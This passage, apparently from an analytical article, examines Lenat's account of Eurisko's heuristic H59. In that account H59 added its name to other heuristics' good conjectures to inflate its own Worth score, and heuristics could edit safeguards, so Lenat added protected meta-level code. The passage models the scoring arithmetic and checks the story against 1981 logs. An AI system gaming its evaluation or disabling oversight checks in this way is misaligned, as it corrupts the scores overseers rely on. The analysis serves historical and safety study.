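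Each useful heuristic gains 3 × 20 − 7 × 5 = 25 points per round. A fourth heuristic, which also starts at 500, makes no conjectures of its own but adds its name to all nine good ones and gains 9 × 20 = 180 points.

| | Each useful heuristic | The signing heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Conjectures made per round | 10 | 0 |
| Good conjectures with its name | 3 | 9 |
| Poor conjectures with its name | 7 | 0 |
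| Worth after one round | 525 | 680 |
| Worth after two rounds | 550 | 860 |
| Worth after three rounds | 575 | 1,000 (the maximum) |

The signing heuristic gains points from every heuristic's good conjectures and loses none for the poor ones. With these numbers, either advantage alone would put it ahead of a useful heuristic. If it signed only one useful heuristic's good conjectures, it would gain 60 points a round, while that heuristic would gain 25. If it signed all 30 conjectures, good and poor, it would gain 180 − 105 = 75.

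The result is worse if the discoverers share the 20 points. Each useful heuristic then gets 10 points for a good conjecture and loses 5 points a round overall, while the signing heuristic gains 90. After 65 rounds the useful heuristics would be down to 175, the level at which H2 could delete them. Lenat didn't say whether Eurisko divided credit or gave each name the full amount.

### Misplaced credit in March 1981

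Eurisko did credit the wrong heuristics on the night of 20 March 1981, though by accident and on a small scale. The error came from H1, whose ThenAddToAgenda slot holds the code for putting a proposed task on the agenda. Lenat's log shows that this code contains the name H1 as a fixed entry after CreditTo. Eurisko therefore credited whatever name was in the code, without working out which heuristic was running.

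When Eurisko copied H1, it usually updated the name after CreditTo. Tasks proposed by H1-1, H1-3, H1-4 and H1-5 each credited the copy that had proposed them. But Eurisko made H1-2 by altering the ThenAddToAgenda slot itself, and the altered code still had H1 after CreditTo. H1-2's tasks are easy to recognize because it was then the only version that proposed tasks for "SubSlots" instead of "Specializations". All of its tasks with a legible entry credit H1.

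In the next round of changes, Eurisko created ten new units from tasks with H1's name on them. Only four came from H1's own proposal, and the other six came from H1-2's. H1's Worth rose during that round, and some of the increase may have been for H1-2's work.

Later in the same round, Eurisko altered the slot again to make H1-11. This time the entry after CreditTo changed from H1 to H1-2, another variant that had nothing to do with what H1-11 would propose. When the program later turned to H5, H1-11 apparently proposed narrowing it, judging by the conjectures, which are numbered in the order of the variants that made them. H1-2 got the credit for that task.

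A third case comes from 29 March. H5's normal code reads the names already on a task, adds H5 to the front, and attaches the resulting list to the new tasks it proposes. Eurisko produced a variant, apparently H5-2, whose code would add H5-1 instead of H5. Of the three cases, this is the closest to what Lenat described, because H5-2 would have added a name to an existing list of contributors. But the name belonged to another variant, and H5-2 proposed no tasks before the session broke down.

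These errors came from the way Eurisko normally edited code. To narrow a piece of code, it replaced a name with the name of something more specific, such as "Slot" with "NonCriterialSlot". It had recorded H1's variants as specializations of H1, so replacing H1 with H1-2 was the same kind of change. Nothing in the sessions marked the name after CreditTo as one Eurisko should not change.

The two sessions therefore contain some parts of the H59 story but not others:

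| Part of the story | Sessions of 20 and 29 March 1981 |
|---|---|
| Heuristics write the credit entries themselves | Yes, in the code of H1 and H5 |
| Eurisko rewrites those entries | Yes, in H1-11 and apparently H5-2 |
| A heuristic gets credit for another's proposals | Yes, H1 and H1-2 |
| A heuristic adds its own name to discoveries it had no part in | No |
| It chooses only discoveries with a high Worth | No |
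| Its Worth rises to about 999 | No; the highest Worth printed for H1 is 713 |

H1 and H1-2 did nothing to obtain their extra credit. H59 would have needed code that looked for conjectures with a high Worth and then added its own name to them. The pieces for such a rule already existed, since H1's conditions include a test called HasHighWorth and H5's actions include adding a name to a list. But Eurisko usually changed one slot at a time, often by a single word, and combining these pieces would have taken a larger change. The program Lenat was running that March could have produced the event he described, but the sessions don't show that it happened.

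A high Worth could also have a simpler cause. On 29 March, Eurisko copied H19 and raised the copy's Worth from 150 to 814, apparently by picking a new number at random. It immediately marked the copy for destruction as a duplicate. In a version without the duplicate test, an ordinary rule could have ended up with a Worth near 999 in the same way, without taking credit for anything. A Worth of 999 would therefore be weak evidence by itself for Lenat's explanation, which depends on his having watched what H59 did.

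Lenat says the heuristic's Worth rose "quickly", and his explanation accounts for that speed better than legitimately earned credit would. H1's Worth was apparently 703 at task 18, judging by the rating of its first proposal, and it gained only ten points by about task 200. At that rate, a heuristic would need more than 5,000 tasks to get from 700 to 999. A heuristic that collected credit from many others could have risen much faster.

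### The missing H59

H59 does not appear in either session. The numbered rules run from H1 to H12 on 20 March and up to H19 on 29 March. Heuristics that Eurisko made have their parent's name followed by a hyphen and a number, so "H59" looks like the name of a rule that a person typed in. The heuristics made from H1 had reached H1-42 by the time the program left H1 on the first night.

A sceptic could take this as a sign that Lenat wrote the rule himself, but it could also have an innocent explanation. He may have changed the name for publication. In the same part of *EURISKO*, he called a machine-made variant of H12 "H12'", whereas the program of March 1981 would have named it H12-1. He may also have renumbered rules he meant to keep. He "hand-smoothed" most of the number theory concepts Eurisko discovered, and could have tidied up a promising heuristic in the same way before he found out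 what it did.

H59 may instead have had no parent. Eurisko created some heuristics, such as the rule against replacing AND with OR, from experience rather than by altering an old one. Its routine for naming conjectures added a hyphen and a number to the stem "Conjec". The same routine with the stem "H" would give H-59, which Lenat could easily have printed as H59.

The number is harder to reconcile with Lenat's statement that H59 was one of the first heuristics Eurisko synthesized. If he numbered rules in order, H59 came after 29 March 1981. Eurisko had made 42 variants of H1 in one night by then, so H59 would not literally have been among the first. Lenat may have meant the first that seemed worth examining, or H59 may have belonged to an earlier version of the program with its own numbering. The log's opening lines date the version of 20 March to February 1981, and Lenat had been working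 on Eurisko since 1976.

Neither *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, which announced the recovery of the program, nor the instructions published with the recovered source mentions H59 or the protected code. H59 could be missing from the source even if the story is true, because the program created it during a run. It would be there only if someone saved it afterwards, and Lenat had little reason to keep a rule that only inflated its own score. The memory images that might have held it are probably lost.

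The protected code is a better search target. A person wrote it, and Eurisko presumably needed it every time it started, so it should be in any complete version of the program saved after Lenat discovered the problem. If it turned up in a dated file, he would have found H59 by that date. Finding the code would confirm that he thought he needed such protection, though some other rule might have been the reason.

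### The protected code

Lenat wrote that it was particularly difficult to prevent "this generic type of finessing" of Eurisko's evaluation mechanism. The word "generic" suggests that he had seen other rules of the same kind, or expected to. The heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, so they "would have access to any safeguards" he might add. If he had written a heuristic to check for false signatures, another heuristic could have edited its conditions or lowered its Worth. He eventually added a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system couldn't modify.

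He reported only that a heuristic could have disabled a safeguard, not that one had. Because Eurisko altered slots at random, this could have happened without a rule aimed at the safeguard.

Lenat had a similar problem when Eurisko worked on Lisp programming. The program discovered the concept of atoms, the basic symbols of Lisp code, and could then overwrite part of the information attached to them, which wrecked the environment it was running in. He wrote that once Eurisko had this ability, the damage was hard to prevent.

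Protecting a small part of the program was a retreat from the original design, in which Eurisko was supposed to be able to improve even its own control code. Lenat reported that attempts to do so had "always resulted in bugs".

Lenat didn't say what the protected part contained. Protecting the code that updated Worth would not have been enough, because H59, as he described it, didn't need to change that code. It supplied a false name, and the normal procedure then credited H59. Lenat would also have had to control which code could write the names. Protected code could, for example, have recorded which heuristic was running when Eurisko made a conjecture, instead of using a name from the heuristic's own code. That would have prevented both H59's trick and the mistakes in H1-2 and H1-11.

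Such a record would also have had to include H3 and H5, which contributed by choosing which slots to alter before work on the new unit began. Even then, a heuristic that ran often but added nothing could have received credit just for being involved.

The March sessions show no sign of the protected code. Eurisko freely changed credit entries and Worth values in the copies it made, and H5 was still writing its own name on 29 March. Either Lenat added the protection later, or it covered something that doesn't show in a log.

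### How the story changed

Lenat wrote that H59 added its name to conjectures as one of the discoverers, while Johnson wrote in 1984 that the heuristic entered its name as the creator of new concepts. Johnson also wrote that it did no useful work, which Lenat had implied but not stated. Johnson may have taken these details from the interview or paraphrased the paper loosely. The March sessions fit both versions equally well, since both conjectures and other concepts had a Worth.

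The greater difference is that Johnson's wording can suggest intent. Johnson wrote that the heuristic had "in effect" learned how to cheat. A reader who overlooks "in effect" would take this to mean that the program understood its scoring system and set out to deceive its author. Lenat had called the behaviour a "bug", in quotation marks. The behaviour required no understanding, because many of Eurisko's new heuristics came from random changes, and one of them might have happened to raise its own Worth.

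Some people call H59 a parasite, which is reasonable because it received credit for other heuristics' work. It might have taken running time from the useful heuristics. It also directly lowered their scores if Eurisko split credit among discoverers, but not if each discoverer received the full amount.

Other short versions wrongly merge the two famous stories, describing a game-playing program that earns points by putting its name on valuable items. Worth was an internal score that no referee or opponent ever saw, and raising it would not have helped a fleet in battle. Eurisko judged fleets by simulated battles, whose results did not depend on the names in a design's Creditors slot.
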